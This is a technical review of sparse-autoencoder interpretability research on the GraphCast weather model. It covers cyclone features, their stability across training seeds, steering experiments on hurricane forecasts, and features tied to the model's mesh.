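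In the reference dictionary at layer 8, feature 613 had the highest median F1, at 0.512. Its median pressure correlation was 0.644 and its median D was 0.180.

For Hurricane Dorian, at least, feature 613 marked the cyclone much better when it was well organised than when it was developing or decaying. In late August 2019, the feature was weak and covered only part of the young cyclone. At 18:00 UTC on 1 September, when Dorian was exceptionally strong, F1 reached 0.846 and the pressure correlation 0.794. Towards the end, the activation faded while the storm still had a footprint.

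### The effective feature number

To find out whether one feature or many match an attribute, Liu and colleagues turned each feature's score x into a share of the total, p = x / Σx, and calculated

N = 1 / Σp²

This effective feature number, N, is 1 if a single feature has the whole score and 4 if four features have equal scores. The four best position features in the reference dictionary have F1 scores of 0.512, 0.203, 0.186 and 0.154. Their shares are 0.485, 0.192, 0.176 and 0.146, and the squares of the shares add up to 0.325. N is therefore 3.08, which is below 4 because the first feature has such a large share.

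The table gives N for the whole reference dictionary, and for the four best position features in each of the five layer-8 dictionaries.

| Attribute | N, whole dictionary | N, top four, range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 18.5 | 3.08–3.94 |
| Pressure structure | 59.5 | 1.16–2.88 |
| Intensity | 703.1 | 2.57–3.97 |
| Overlap of position and pressure structure | 4.38 | 1.39–2.88 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that GraphCast's cyclone information is "distributed but partially bundled", meaning that many features relate to each attribute, while a smaller group relates to both position and pressure. In the reference dictionary, features 613 and 881 belong to that smaller group. Features 1710 and 1290 also overlap with cyclones but correlate negatively with pressure, so they tend to be more active away from the deepest part of the low.

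A long tail of poor matches raises N considerably, so the figure of 18.5 does not mean that about 18 features locate cyclones well. For N to be that large, the F1 scores of the whole dictionary must add up to at least 2.59. The top four features contribute only 1.06, so at least 59 per cent of the total comes from features with an F1 of 0.154 or less.

The intensity figure needs even more caution, because a feature can score well without tracking intensity. The score is

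1 − (median |D| of the feature) / (median |D| of a feature that is always zero)

with negative values set to zero. Take three storms with rescaled intensities of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40. A feature that is always zero has a median error of 0.25. One that stays at 0.25 for every storm has a median error of 0.15 and scores 0.4, even though it cannot tell a weak storm from a strong one. By comparison, feature 613 scores at most 0.29, since its median D is 0.180 and the error of the zero feature is 0.252. Many of the 703 effective features may therefore describe general conditions, such as warm, humid air over a tropical ocean, which are present at a moderate level in most cyclones. A correlation between activation and intensity across storms would separate those features from ones that respond to strength.

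Some overlap between position and pressure is expected, because a cyclone is a compact area of low pressure and a feature that is strongest at its centre will tend to score well on both. Liu and colleagues list this as one of three possible sources of the pattern, along with GraphCast's own representation and the way the SAE splits that representation, but their analysis does not separate them.

### What changed between seeds

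The leading feature's median F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512 across the five layer-8 dictionaries, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. The reference seed, the source of most of the detailed results, had the highest score and the widest lead. A team that trained only once could have reported a clear cyclone feature or two nearly equal candidates, depending on the seed. In another dictionary, feature 277 matched position best, but feature 3984 matched pressure structure best among the top four position features.

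Feature splitting could explain the lower scores, since it lowers the best single-feature F1 without losing information. Scoring the two leading features together, counting a node as a detection when either is active, would show whether the gap closes.

The evidence that the overall organisation recurs is weaker than the evidence that cyclone features do. Liu and colleagues compared the seeds using only the top four features, for which N must lie between 1 and 4. Four random numbers between 0 and 1 typically give an N of about 3, so N could easily fall within the position and intensity ranges by chance. They also chose four after inspecting the reference dictionary. A more demanding test would compare N for the full dictionaries and for cyclone footprints moved to the wrong longitudes.

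Liu and colleagues did not match individual features between runs, so it is unknown whether the five leading features point in similar directions. Anyone could check this using the trained dictionaries they published. Comparing every feature in one dictionary with every feature in another takes about 8.6 billion multiplications, which a graphics processor completes in a fraction of a second.

### From the present storm to the storm six hours ahead

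The leading position feature had a positive median pressure correlation at every layer and in every seed. In the reference seed, the correlation ranged from 0.379 to 0.741 across layers. GraphCast therefore has a recognisable cyclone signal from the first processor layer to the last, although the dictionary and its features differ at each layer.

To see which time that signal refers to, Liu and colleagues scored the leading feature in each of the 80 dictionaries twice, using the same activations, against the cyclone at the current time t and at t + 6 hours. The median F1 was no higher for the later position than for the current one through layer 7, but it was higher from layer 8 onward. Pressure structure showed the same change from layer 9, and the intensity measure hardly changed.

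A forecasting model should behave this way. GraphCast's decoder has to turn the final node states, together with the encoder's vectors for the grid points, into the change over the next six hours. For a moving cyclone, that change includes falling pressure where the storm is going and rising pressure where it has been. If the final node states described only the storm's present position, the decoder would have to compute the movement itself. The result is also more convincing because the team picked each leading feature for its match with the present storm, which works against finding a better match with the future one.

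A storm moving at 20 km/h travels only 120 km in six hours, roughly the spacing between mesh nodes. If its footprint is a circle 400 km across, the F1 between its present and future footprints is 0.62. Calculating this persistence score for each real storm would show how large a difference is possible. For a nearly stationary cyclone, the two footprints coincide, so the comparison cannot distinguish the present from the future.

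A storm-motion control would address a larger uncertainty. GraphCast receives the atmosphere at t − 6 hours as well as at t, so it can estimate the next position by continuing in a straight line:

x(t + 6) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − 6)

A feature that only extrapolated the storm's recent motion would match the future position better than the present one, without any calculation of how the surrounding winds steer the cyclone. The control is to move the present footprint by the storm's last six-hour displacement and score the feature against the shifted footprint. If the deep-layer features match the real future position better than this extrapolated one, GraphCast has added something beyond continued motion. Storms that turn or stall would be the most informative, such as Dorian, which almost stopped over the northern Bahamas in early September 2019. Scoring the same features at t + 12 hours would show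 whether they fit the forecast time specifically or just extend ahead of the storm.

### Atmospheric rivers across depth

Cyclones may be an unusually favourable case because they are compact and easy to track. *Mechanistic interpretability of atmospheric rivers in GraphCast* (Mathai, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) examines a less compact phenomenon. According to Liu and colleagues, it reports SAE features that track the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist across processor depth. Tracking intensity goes further than MacMillan and Ouellette's F1 scores, which measure only how well features detect a river's presence. The persistence suggests that signals lasting through many layers are not limited to cyclones.

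An early-layer feature that tracks a river's intensity could reflect GraphCast's humidity and wind inputs fairly directly, so a GraphCast with random weights would be a useful comparison. Liu and colleagues also note that the river analysis used one SAE per layer, so it is unclear how much its features depend on the seed.

When researchers train a separate SAE at every layer and find a similar-looking feature for either phenomenon in each one, this "persistence" shows that the information is available at each depth. It does not show that the same direction runs through the network or that one feature causes the next. Liu and colleagues suggest aligning features or subspaces between layers to follow how the information moves.

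### Before one feature becomes "the" cyclone feature

A reader should first ask for results from several seeds, including how much the top feature's score varies between seeds and how far it exceeds the second-best score in each. Researchers should choose the feature using data from some years and report its score on others, because the best of 4,096 candidates will score slightly higher on the data used to choose it.

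The leading features from different runs should also match, meaning that their directions are similar and they are active at the same nodes and times. Lim and colleagues checked the second condition in their language model, where matched features had a median activation correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. If the cyclone features don't match but lie in the same small subspace, the subspace is a better candidate for the cyclone label than any single feature.

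A team with only one dictionary can estimate which features are likely to recur. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.869. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to its ten nearest neighbours, and features with closer neighbours were more stable. The predictor would need recalibrating for GraphCast, since its AUROC was 0.414, worse than chance, when it was moved unchanged from Pythia to GPT-2. Rescaling the statistics raised this to 0.772. Liu and colleagues' five runs per layer could provide the stability labels for this recalibration.

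Repeated runs of the decomposition on a randomly initialised GraphCast would provide another check. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared. A cyclone feature that recurs equally often in trained and random versions of GraphCast would be weak evidence of learning.

The last comparison is with a linear probe on all 512 channels, fitted and tested on the same storms. If the probe locates cyclones much more accurately than the best feature, that feature misses much of the cyclone information, and it would be wrong to call it "the" cyclone feature even if every seed reproduced it.

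## Changing a feature during the forecast and measuring the result

Researchers test whether a forecast depends on a feature by changing the feature while the model runs and comparing the result with the unmodified forecast. MacMillan and Ouellette did this for Hurricane Ida in GraphCast, and Gu and Last did it for seven storms.

### Why a match with the weather does not show use

Suppose GraphCast's first eight layers compute a storm signal and store it along two directions, but later layers use only one of them. Comparing activations with the weather would give features along both directions the same F1 score, even though removing the feature along the unused direction would not change the forecast.

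Both kinds of mismatch occur in real networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects with ones from another image flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the objects, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

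*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks by the evidence they need. Correlations support claims about what researchers can read from a layer, and interventions support claims about how changing that layer affects the output under the conditions tested. Neither establishes that a feature is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, or that the effect carries over to new cases.

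### Scaling one feature in a running forecast

MacMillan and Ouellette first split the latent vector at each node into the SAE's reconstruction and the part that the SAE misses:

v = v̂ + e, with v̂ = W_dec α + b

They then multiply the activation of one feature, α_f, by 1 + γ and leave the other activations alone. With α̃ for the changed list, the new latent vector is

v_mod = W_dec α̃ + b + e

Adding e back matters because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. Without it, the forecast would change even at γ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a simpler form:

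v_mod = v + γ α_f w_f

where w_f is the feature's direction. The constant, the error and all the other features cancel. If a feature has an activation of 6 at some node and γ is 0.1, the procedure adds a vector of length 0.6 there. Where the feature is inactive, it adds nothing. Setting γ to −1 removes the feature completely, which is ablation.

GraphCast's remaining eight layers then run on the modified node vectors. The edge vectors stay unchanged, so layer 9 receives node vectors that represent a strengthened storm and edge vectors that still represent the original one.

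Since GraphCast discards its latent states after each six-hour step, the researcher has to repeat the change at every step. Its effect on the weather carries over, however, which can create a feedback loop. A stronger storm in the next input activates the feature more, which makes the next change larger. Suppose each change multiplies the storm's strength by 1 + 0.2γ. After 40 steps, the storm is about 1.5 times as strong with a γ of 0.05, 2.2 times with 0.1, and 45 times with 0.5. The example shows why a large γ can have quite a different effect from a small one, although real storms don't grow this way for ten days.

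### Hurricane Ida at seven settings

MacMillan and Ouellette started GraphCast at 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify into a Category 4 storm. They scaled the cyclone feature, number 3243, at layer 8 for 40 steps (ten days), with γ set to −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5.

As γ increased, the maximum wind at 10 m rose steadily and the minimum sea-level pressure fell. At γ = +0.5, the storm reached an unphysical intensity. In all the other runs, it kept roughly its original path and weakened after landfall. MacMillan and Ouellette write that every tropical cyclone they tested responded in a similar way, but they show results only for Ida.

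The experiment shows that changing this direction at layer 8 changes the storm's predicted intensity. The runs with negative γ are more informative about ordinary forecasts, because a halved activation is probably within the range that GraphCast produces for weaker storms. Amplifying the feature in a strong storm can create a latent state that never occurs in normal use.

The steady response is weaker evidence than it looks. For a small change at one node, the effect on the storm's central pressure is approximately

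Δp ≈ γ α_f (g · w_f)

where g is the gradient of that pressure with respect to the latent vector. Nearly any direction has some component along g, so nearly any direction will deepen the storm when pushed one way and weaken it when pushed the other. What could make feature 3243 special is the size of its effect. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√512, or 0.04, with g. A feature with a similarity of 0.5 would have about 11 times the effect of a typical random direction.

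MacMillan and Ouellette report no run with random directions, so this ratio is unknown for Ida. They also report no run with an unrelated feature. They report no limit on where the change applied, so the scaling also acted on any other storm where the feature was active.

One of their aims was to find out whether feature 3243 is a deeper representation of a hurricane or only a threshold on vorticity. Steering the forecast toward a stronger storm cannot distinguish the two, because Gu and Last later deepened storms by amplifying a feature they had labelled low-level vorticity.

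### Three checks of physical balance

If steering deepened the low only in the pressure field, the other variables would no longer be consistent with the pressure. MacMillan and Ouellette tested for this with three relations.

Hydrostatic balance links the temperature of a layer of air to its thickness, since warm air takes up more room. Between a lower and an upper pressure level,

(T_lower + T_upper) / 2 ≈ g (Z_upper − Z_lower) / (R ln(p_lower / p_upper))

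Here T is virtual temperature (temperature adjusted for humidity), Z is height, g is now gravitational acceleration and R is the gas constant for dry air. GraphCast predicts temperature, humidity and geopotential as separate outputs, so the two sides of the equation can differ, and the residual is the difference between them. For the layer from 850 to 500 hPa, a residual of 1 K corresponds to a mismatch of about 15.5 m in thickness.

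Mass continuity requires air that flows together to go somewhere, usually up or down:

∇ · **v** + ∂ω/∂p = 0

where **v** is the horizontal wind and ω the vertical velocity in pressure units.

The third relation, gradient wind balance, applies to the circular flow around a storm. The pressure force towards the centre roughly equals the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + f v

where v is the wind speed around the eye, r the distance from it and f the Coriolis parameter. At 28° N and 100 km from the centre, raising the wind from 40 to 44 m/s requires a height gradient about 19 per cent steeper. A steered storm passes only if both fields change by matching amounts.

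The first two relations largely held for Ida when MacMillan and Ouellette averaged the squared residuals. At intermediate settings, the wind they calculated from the height gradient also agreed well with the forecast wind.

The gradient wind test is the most demanding because it checks the storm itself, where an area average can hide a local fault. Suppose the ordinary residual is 0.2 K everywhere and steering adds an independent error of 5 K within 300 km of the eye. The global root-mean-square residual would rise only to 0.23 K.

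Hydrostatic balance is also easy for these models to satisfy, so a small residual does not show that a storm is realistic. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that deterministic AI models stay at least as close to the balance as ERA5 does between 850 and 500 hPa for the first ten days. ERA5 itself has a residual of about 0.2 K at low levels, according to *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues, 2025). In the same study, fine-tuning a weather model to respect the balance reduced its residual in the lowest two layers to below 0.05 K.

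The choice of levels to check also matters. In 20 long rollouts of FourCastNet 3, Wang and colleagues found the largest imbalance in the tropical stratosphere, between 50 and 100 hPa, where a check confined to the lower atmosphere could have missed it. The imbalance crossed their alarm threshold a median of 66 days before the rollout broke down.

### Balance as self-repair

MacMillan and Ouellette caution that their result, a balanced storm, might reflect GraphCast's ability to repair a disturbed state more than the quality of the feature.

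An experiment on another model makes this plausible. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) gave Pangu-Weather an unbalanced input by lowering the 500 hPa surface by 100 m over part of the North Pacific without changing the wind or temperature. After one hour, air in the forecast was flowing into the low at about 5 m/s. By six hours, the wind blew nearly parallel to the height contours, as balance requires, and the low had weakened from 100 m to 58 m.

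Each GraphCast step covers six hours, so if the model behaves similarly, even a crude push towards low pressure could turn into a balanced storm within a step or two. Hakim and Masanam also added weak lows to the subtropical Atlantic. Those deeper than about 5 hPa grew into hurricanes, which suggests that the initial disturbance does not have to be realistic to produce a realistic storm.

*On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) reports that Pangu-Weather's wind and geopotential become less consistent with each other as lead time increases, so machine-learning forecasts are not automatically balanced. Ida's agreement with gradient wind balance at moderate settings is therefore a real result, but it is unclear how much of it comes from feature 3243. A direct test would push the latent state in random directions, hard enough to change Ida's pressure as much as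 the feature does, and repeat the gradient wind check. If those storms were also balanced, the balance would come from the rest of GraphCast.

Researchers who study language models use "self-repair" in a slightly different sense, to mean that later layers compensate for a part of the model that has been removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which MacMillan and Ouellette cite, describes this happening when attention layers are removed. The removals still had an effect, but the compensation made it much smaller. In GraphCast, such compensation would make a feature look less important than it is.

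Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts already oppose the signal in the normal model, rather than switching on in response to damage, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. In four language models, they varied a signal in small steps and measured 81 directions that depend on it. For 68 of them, the contribution to the output changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. The response levelled off once the signal left its natural range.

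If weather models behave similarly, changes of 5 or 10 per cent are better evidence of how GraphCast normally works than a change of 50 per cent. One could measure the features at layers 9 to 16 after a single modified step, before the altered forecast is fed back into the model, to see which of them oppose feature 3243.

MacMillan and Ouellette also suggest using steering to generate unlikely storms without running large ensembles. The origin of the balance matters less for this purpose, but a rival method does not alter the model. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradient descent to find small changes to the initial weather that would send Hurricane Fiona of 2022 along a path like Hurricane Sandy's. The resulting storm was more than 20 hPa deeper than Sandy. Meteorologists can compare the altered initial weather with the uncertainty of observations, whereas a steered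 forecast depends on an artificial change to the model's internal state at every step.

### Seven rapidly intensifying storms

GraphCast regularly predicts too little deepening in storms that intensify fast. Gu and Last asked whether individual features could weaken or correct such forecasts. They ran 96-hour forecasts (16 steps) for Ida, Michael (2018), Haishen and Goni (both 2020), Haiyan (2013), Patricia (2015) and Wilma (2005).

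They changed features 2401 and 3316 but not the cyclone feature, which is in the same dictionary. They associate feature 2401 with rising air and call it a convection feature, and they associate feature 3316 with low-level vorticity.

Their operator changes only the part of the activation that exceeds its normal level:

α′ = α + (c − 1) max(α − α_normal, 0)

The normal level is the feature's typical activation at the same place and time of year on storm-free days. If the activation is 8 and the normal level is 2, c = 0 lowers it to 2, c = 1 leaves it at 8, and c = 3 raises it to 20. For studying storms, scaling the difference from normal is better than removing the whole feature because it leaves the background tropical atmosphere unchanged.

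Where the normal level is zero, c = 3 triples the activation. In the earlier experiment, an increase of only 50 per cent made Ida run away. The two experiments used different features, run lengths and areas, so the sizes of these increases can't be compared directly as measures of strength.

Gu and Last applied the change within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position and kept this area fixed throughout the forecast. A storm travelling in a straight line at 20 km/h would leave the area after 75 hours, so the intervention's effect could weaken towards the end of some runs.

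Setting c = 0, which removes a feature's excess, made the storms deepen less in the forecasts. The median reduction over the seven storms was 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. These effects are moderate, less than half of the unmodified forecasts' median pressure error of 6.4 hPa. They fit with Liu and colleagues' finding that several features carry information about a cyclone, so removing one leaves the others in place.

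### What the controls rule out

Gu and Last compared the two features with three control features that are centred in the tropics and active as often worldwide, to within 15 per cent. They chose the controls before seeing any results. Removing the excess of these controls took away a median of less than 0.1 hPa.

The contrast looks decisive, but the controls were hardly active where it mattered. Inside the storms, they reached only about 2 per cent of the level of the convection features. If they were exactly as powerful per unit of activation as feature 2401, removing them would be expected to cost about

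0.02 × 2.5 hPa = 0.05 hPa

which is also below 0.1. The comparison shows that an equally common feature does not matter if it is almost absent from the storm. It cannot show that the convection direction has more influence than another direction would at the same strength.

The second set of controls addresses that question. For the group of convection features, Gu and Last drew five random directions at right angles to the group and applied them with the same length at every node. But they give no figure for the outcome, and they did not run this control for vorticity. If the dictionary contains a feature that is just as active in cyclones but unrelated to their strength, such as one for high cloud or ocean surface, it would be a useful additional control.

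Gu and Last also measured cyclone feature 3243 in the Ida forecast. Doubling the three convection features raised its total activation after 48 hours from about 115 to 163, and doubling three vorticity features raised it to 190, compared with 213 in the run with ERA5 inputs. This confirms that the storm became stronger in the model's internal state as well as in its forecast. It doesn't show that feature 3243 passes the effect on to the forecast, since anything that strengthens the storm should activate a cyclone feature. Holding 3243 at its original level while amplifying the other features would test that.

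### Choosing the setting with hindsight

Gu and Last tested whether amplification improves forecasts by trying five values of c from 1.25 to 3 on each storm. They measured the root-mean-square error of the storm's minimum sea-level pressure against ERA5 during intensification. At the best value of c for each storm, amplifying the convection feature reduced this error by a median of 51 per cent, and amplifying the vorticity feature reduced it by a median of 42 per cent.

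A forecaster cannot use these settings, because finding them requires knowing how the storm turned out. Picking the best result also tends to produce an apparent gain, since the unmodified forecast is always an option. Suppose five settings changed the error by independent random amounts averaging zero, with a standard deviation of 2 hPa. The best of them would still seem to reduce the error by about 2.3 hPa on average.

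Gu and Last therefore repeated the scoring with a leave-one-out rule, which chooses c for each storm from the results on the other six. They also tested a plain bias correction. At each lead time, it averages the difference between ERA5 and GraphCast over the other six storms and adds that average to the predicted pressure. The errors are in hPa.

| Storm | Unmodified | Convection, best c in hindsight | Convection, c from other storms | Vorticity, c from other storms | Bias correction |
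|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

Haishen shows how the advantage disappears. Its error is lowest, at 2.37 hPa, with a setting of 1.5. The median error for the other six storms is lowest with a setting of 2.5, at 4.90 hPa, narrowly below the 4.96 hPa for a setting of 2. A setting of 2.5 makes Haishen far too deep and raises its error to 12.88 hPa, compared with 4.87 hPa for the unmodified forecast. A setting of 2 would also have been worse than the unmodified forecast, with an error of 7.02 hPa.

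For convection, the median error under the fair rule is 7.43 hPa, which is worse than leaving the feature unchanged. Forecasts for five of the seven storms still improved, most of them slightly, but those for Haishen and Haiyan became much worse. This would make the method hard to use in practice unless the bad cases could be identified from the initial state. Gu and Last propose testing whether the feature's activity before amplification identifies them.

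A smaller test in the Southern Hemisphere is more encouraging. Gu and Last doubled the group of convection features in five storms, using the same setting for each. The error fell by 5 to 70 per cent in four storms and rose by 9 per cent in the fifth.

The vorticity feature passes the leave-one-out test. The rule selects c = 3 for every storm, and the median error drops to 2.54 hPa. Since 3 is the largest value tested, the best setting may be higher. Bias correction, which needs no access to the model's internal states, does about as well. Its median error is 2.28 hPa, and it has the lowest error for four storms, compared with three for the vorticity feature.

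Both methods succeed partly because of the choice of storms. All seven intensified rapidly, and GraphCast tends to make such storms too weak, so almost anything that deepens them will reduce the error. Gu and Last point out that this favours the bias correction, which they fitted only to such storms. It also favours a fixed c of 3. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which storms will intensify rapidly, and neither method has been tested to see whether it wrongly deepens the others.

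Some of the differences are too small to be meaningful. The unmodified forecast for Haishen has an error of 4.87 hPa in the table but 4.59 hPa in the vorticity series, and the two should be identical. Gu and Last found that repeated runs matched their published errors to within 0.5 hPa, so the 0.12 hPa improvement for Patricia from modifying convection is indistinguishable from no change.

Steering has one advantage over bias correction, which alters only a single reported number. Steering changes the whole simulated storm, so wind, rain and later development can change with the pressure. The score uses only pressure, so whether those other fields become more accurate is untested.

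Gu and Last also tried to restore what the forecast was missing. For each of seven storms, they took the average difference at layer 8 between runs with ERA5 inputs and free-running forecasts of the other six, and added it to the storm's forecast. The error fell in five storms. It fell in only four when they used the storm's own difference, which should have worked better, and they regard the test as inconclusive.

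### When ERA5 is too weak

All these errors are relative to ERA5, which is itself inaccurate for these storms. Its grid is too coarse to resolve a cyclone's core, so its minimum pressures for the seven cyclones are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements. *Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Representation in JRA-3Q over ERA5* (Han, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) found that ERA5 and two Japanese reanalyses all give minimum pressures that are too high for the strongest cyclones.

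Reducing the median error from 6.40 to 2.54 hPa thus brings GraphCast closer to ERA5, which is itself wrong by more than 40 hPa. Some runs could rank differently if they were compared with the actual storms. At c = 3, the convection feature made Haishen deeper than it was in ERA5, which gave an error of 16.1 hPa, but that forecast may have been closer to the actual typhoon than any of the forecasts with smaller errors.

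Scoring against observed pressures would be more relevant to forecasting, but ERA5 is a reasonable reference for testing whether GraphCast reproduces what it learned. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that two recent probabilistic models still underestimate peak cyclone winds, even after fine-tuning on operational analyses.

For users who only want better intensity forecasts, the obvious alternative to steering is a correction trained on observations. Gomez, Poulain--Auzeau and colleagues (2025), in *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models*, trained such corrections on the output of Pangu-Weather and a version of FourCastNet. The corrected forecasts were reliable up to five days ahead, and even linear corrections extracted useful information beyond what the initial conditions contained. Steering would have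 to outperform these corrections on observed storms to count as a forecasting tool.

### A checklist for steering claims

1. What does the claim say? A changed forecast shows that the direction can influence the output. To show that the model normally relies on it, researchers need to weaken the feature within its natural range and get a larger effect than with controls.
2. How large is the push? *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) rescales its steering vector to the difference between two activations that occur naturally. For a cyclone, the natural yardstick would be the difference between the model's own states for a weaker and a stronger storm.
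3. How many random directions of equal length did the researchers try? If the feature beats all of five, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 6. With 50 it is 1 in 51. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) starts with five and extends the test to 50 at its main setting.
4. Are the comparison features active inside the storm, at a similar strength?
5. Is the intervention complete and selective? *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) names both requirements for experiments that remove information. Removing one of several cyclone features is incomplete, and a direction that overlaps with humidity is not selective.
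6. Does the effect appear at several small settings, in both directions, and with a dictionary trained from another seed?
7. Did the researchers choose the setting on different storms from those they report, and did they include storms that never intensified?
8. Does steering beat a simple correction of the output, measured against observations?
9. If the claim rests on physical balance, did the researchers measure it close to the storm, compare it with ERA5's own imbalance, and run the same check on storms steered in random directions?

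## Telling effects of the mesh apart from the weather

GraphCast does its calculations on a network of points called a mesh. The features that researchers have steered in storms follow the weather around the globe, but a few others in the same GraphCast dictionary stay at fixed mesh points, whatever the weather there. The fixed features seem to reflect the mesh, and a researcher could mislabel them as weather patterns.

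### One round of message passing

In symbols, the message passing in one GraphCast layer, for a link from node s to node r, is

mₛᵣ = MLP_edge(eₛᵣ, vₛ, vᵣ)

vᵣ ← vᵣ + MLP_node(vᵣ, Σₛ mₛᵣ)

eₛᵣ ← eₛᵣ + mₛᵣ

Here vₛ and vᵣ are the latent vectors at the two nodes, and eₛᵣ is the edge state, a vector that belongs to the link. Each of these vectors has 512 numbers. MLP_edge and MLP_node are small networks that compute the messages and the updates, respectively. The sum covers every link that ends at r, and an arrow means the result replaces the old value. Within a layer, all links share one MLP_edge and all nodes share one MLP_node, but each layer has its own weights.

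An edge state starts with only the link's geometry, given as four numbers for its length and direction, which the encoder expands to 512. This starting state is the same in every forecast. Each layer then adds its message, so the edge state after layer 8 is the encoded geometry plus the first eight messages along that link.

A node vector cannot replace the record in the edge states, because the node receives only the sum of its messages. Two situations with identical node vectors after layer 8 can still lead to different forecasts if their edge states differ. Published SAEs of GraphCast nevertheless leave out the edge states. MacMillan and Ouellette compare edge states to an attention mask and accept that a fuller account would include them.

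### Why some nodes are hubs

GraphCast's mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Each refinement adds a node in the middle of every side, which splits each triangle into four. After r refinements, the mesh has 10 × 4^r + 2 nodes, or 40,962 for r = 6. It has 60 × 4^r links, counting both directions, and GraphCast keeps the links of all seven meshes:

60 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096) = 327,660

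A node from a coarse mesh remains in every finer one and gains six new neighbours in each one, or five if it is one of the original corners. A node that first appears at refinement r therefore receives 6 × (7 − r) links, and an original corner receives 5 × 7 = 35.

| Refinement at which the node appears | Nodes | Share of nodes | Links received | Typical length of its longest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
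| 0 (original corners) | 12 | 0.03% | 35 | 7,050 km |
| 1 | 30 | 0.07% | 36 | 3,800 km |
| 2 | 120 | 0.3% | 30 | 1,900 km |
| 3 | 480 | 1.2% | 24 | 960 km |
| 4 | 1,920 | 4.7% | 18 | 480 km |
| 5 | 7,680 | 18.7% | 12 | 240 km |
| 6 | 30,720 | 75.0% | 6 | 120 km |

Sixteen layers could carry information only about 1,900 km over the 120 km links alone. With the long links, every node is at most six steps from an original corner, and any two corners are at most three steps apart, so 15 steps are enough to connect any two nodes. *FastNet* (2025) describes another 16-layer forecaster that keeps the links of every refinement level, with fine links for local information and coarse ones for global signals.

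The drawback is that nodes under the same weather can receive different updates. An original corner adds up 35 messages, while the node next to it adds up 6. A normalisation step gives all messages roughly the same size, so the corner's sum is nearly six times as large as its neighbour's if the messages agree and about 2.4 times as large if they are unrelated. A second normalisation evens out the size of the node updates but not their direction.

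An SAE applies the same dictionary to every node, a mismatch that MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge. If the mesh shifts the latent vector by 20 units at the 42 nodes with 35 or 36 links, it adds

20² × 42 / 40,962 = 0.41

to the total variance. That is ten times the 0.04 that an equal shift under cyclones would add, so a direction for the hubs would reduce the SAE's training error more than a direction for cyclones.

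This effect can occur in GraphCast without any training, because the hubs would add up more messages even if the network's weights were random. MacMillan and Ouellette have already trained a dictionary on a network with random weights. Searching that dictionary for mesh patterns would show how much of the effect comes from the architecture alone.

### Moving the weather and watching the features

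MacMillan and Ouellette found features whose average activation outlines the mesh and called them grid-locked. They consider these features spurious and undesirable for interpretation, but leave open whether they harm the forecast. Nodes with different connections naturally differ somewhat. However, the laws of physics do not depend on where a mesh node lies, so a strong mesh pattern could also be a bias.

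An average map cannot separate the mesh from geography, since deserts and mountain ranges stay in place too. Gu and Last therefore rotated GraphCast's input in longitude by 45°, 90°, 135°, 180° and 270° and checked whether each feature's activity stayed or moved. Their score is

s = corr(rotated run, original pattern left in place) − corr(rotated run, original pattern moved with the weather)

Rotating the weather 90° east moves a hurricane from the Gulf of Mexico to the Sahara. A cyclone feature should then activate over the Sahara and have a score s well below zero, while a feature tied to mesh nodes should score close to 1. Gu and Last call a feature grid-locked if s is at least 0.5 at all five rotation angles. Six of the 4,096 features in the dictionary meet this criterion.

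The count of six may be too low. GraphCast's mesh has a triangle centred on each pole, so rotating the mesh by 120° maps it onto itself. For a pattern with the same threefold symmetry, a 135° rotation is equivalent to a 15° rotation, which hardly moves a broad patch of activity. Gu and Last exclude an angle if the feature's pattern looks the same after that rotation, but a partial resemblance could still lower the score to below 0.5.

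### What should happen to land, terrain and sunlight?

Several of GraphCast's inputs describe the location rather than the weather: the land–sea mask, the height of the ground, and the position of each point. Sunlight and local time also depend on longitude. Gu and Last describe the rotated inputs only as fields such as wind and temperature, but how to interpret the test depends on which other inputs were rotated too.

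| Inputs that move | What a feature that stays could depend on |
|---|---|
| Weather only | mesh, coordinates, land, terrain, sunlight |
| Weather, sunlight and local time, land, terrain | mesh, coordinates |
| All inputs, including coordinates | mesh |

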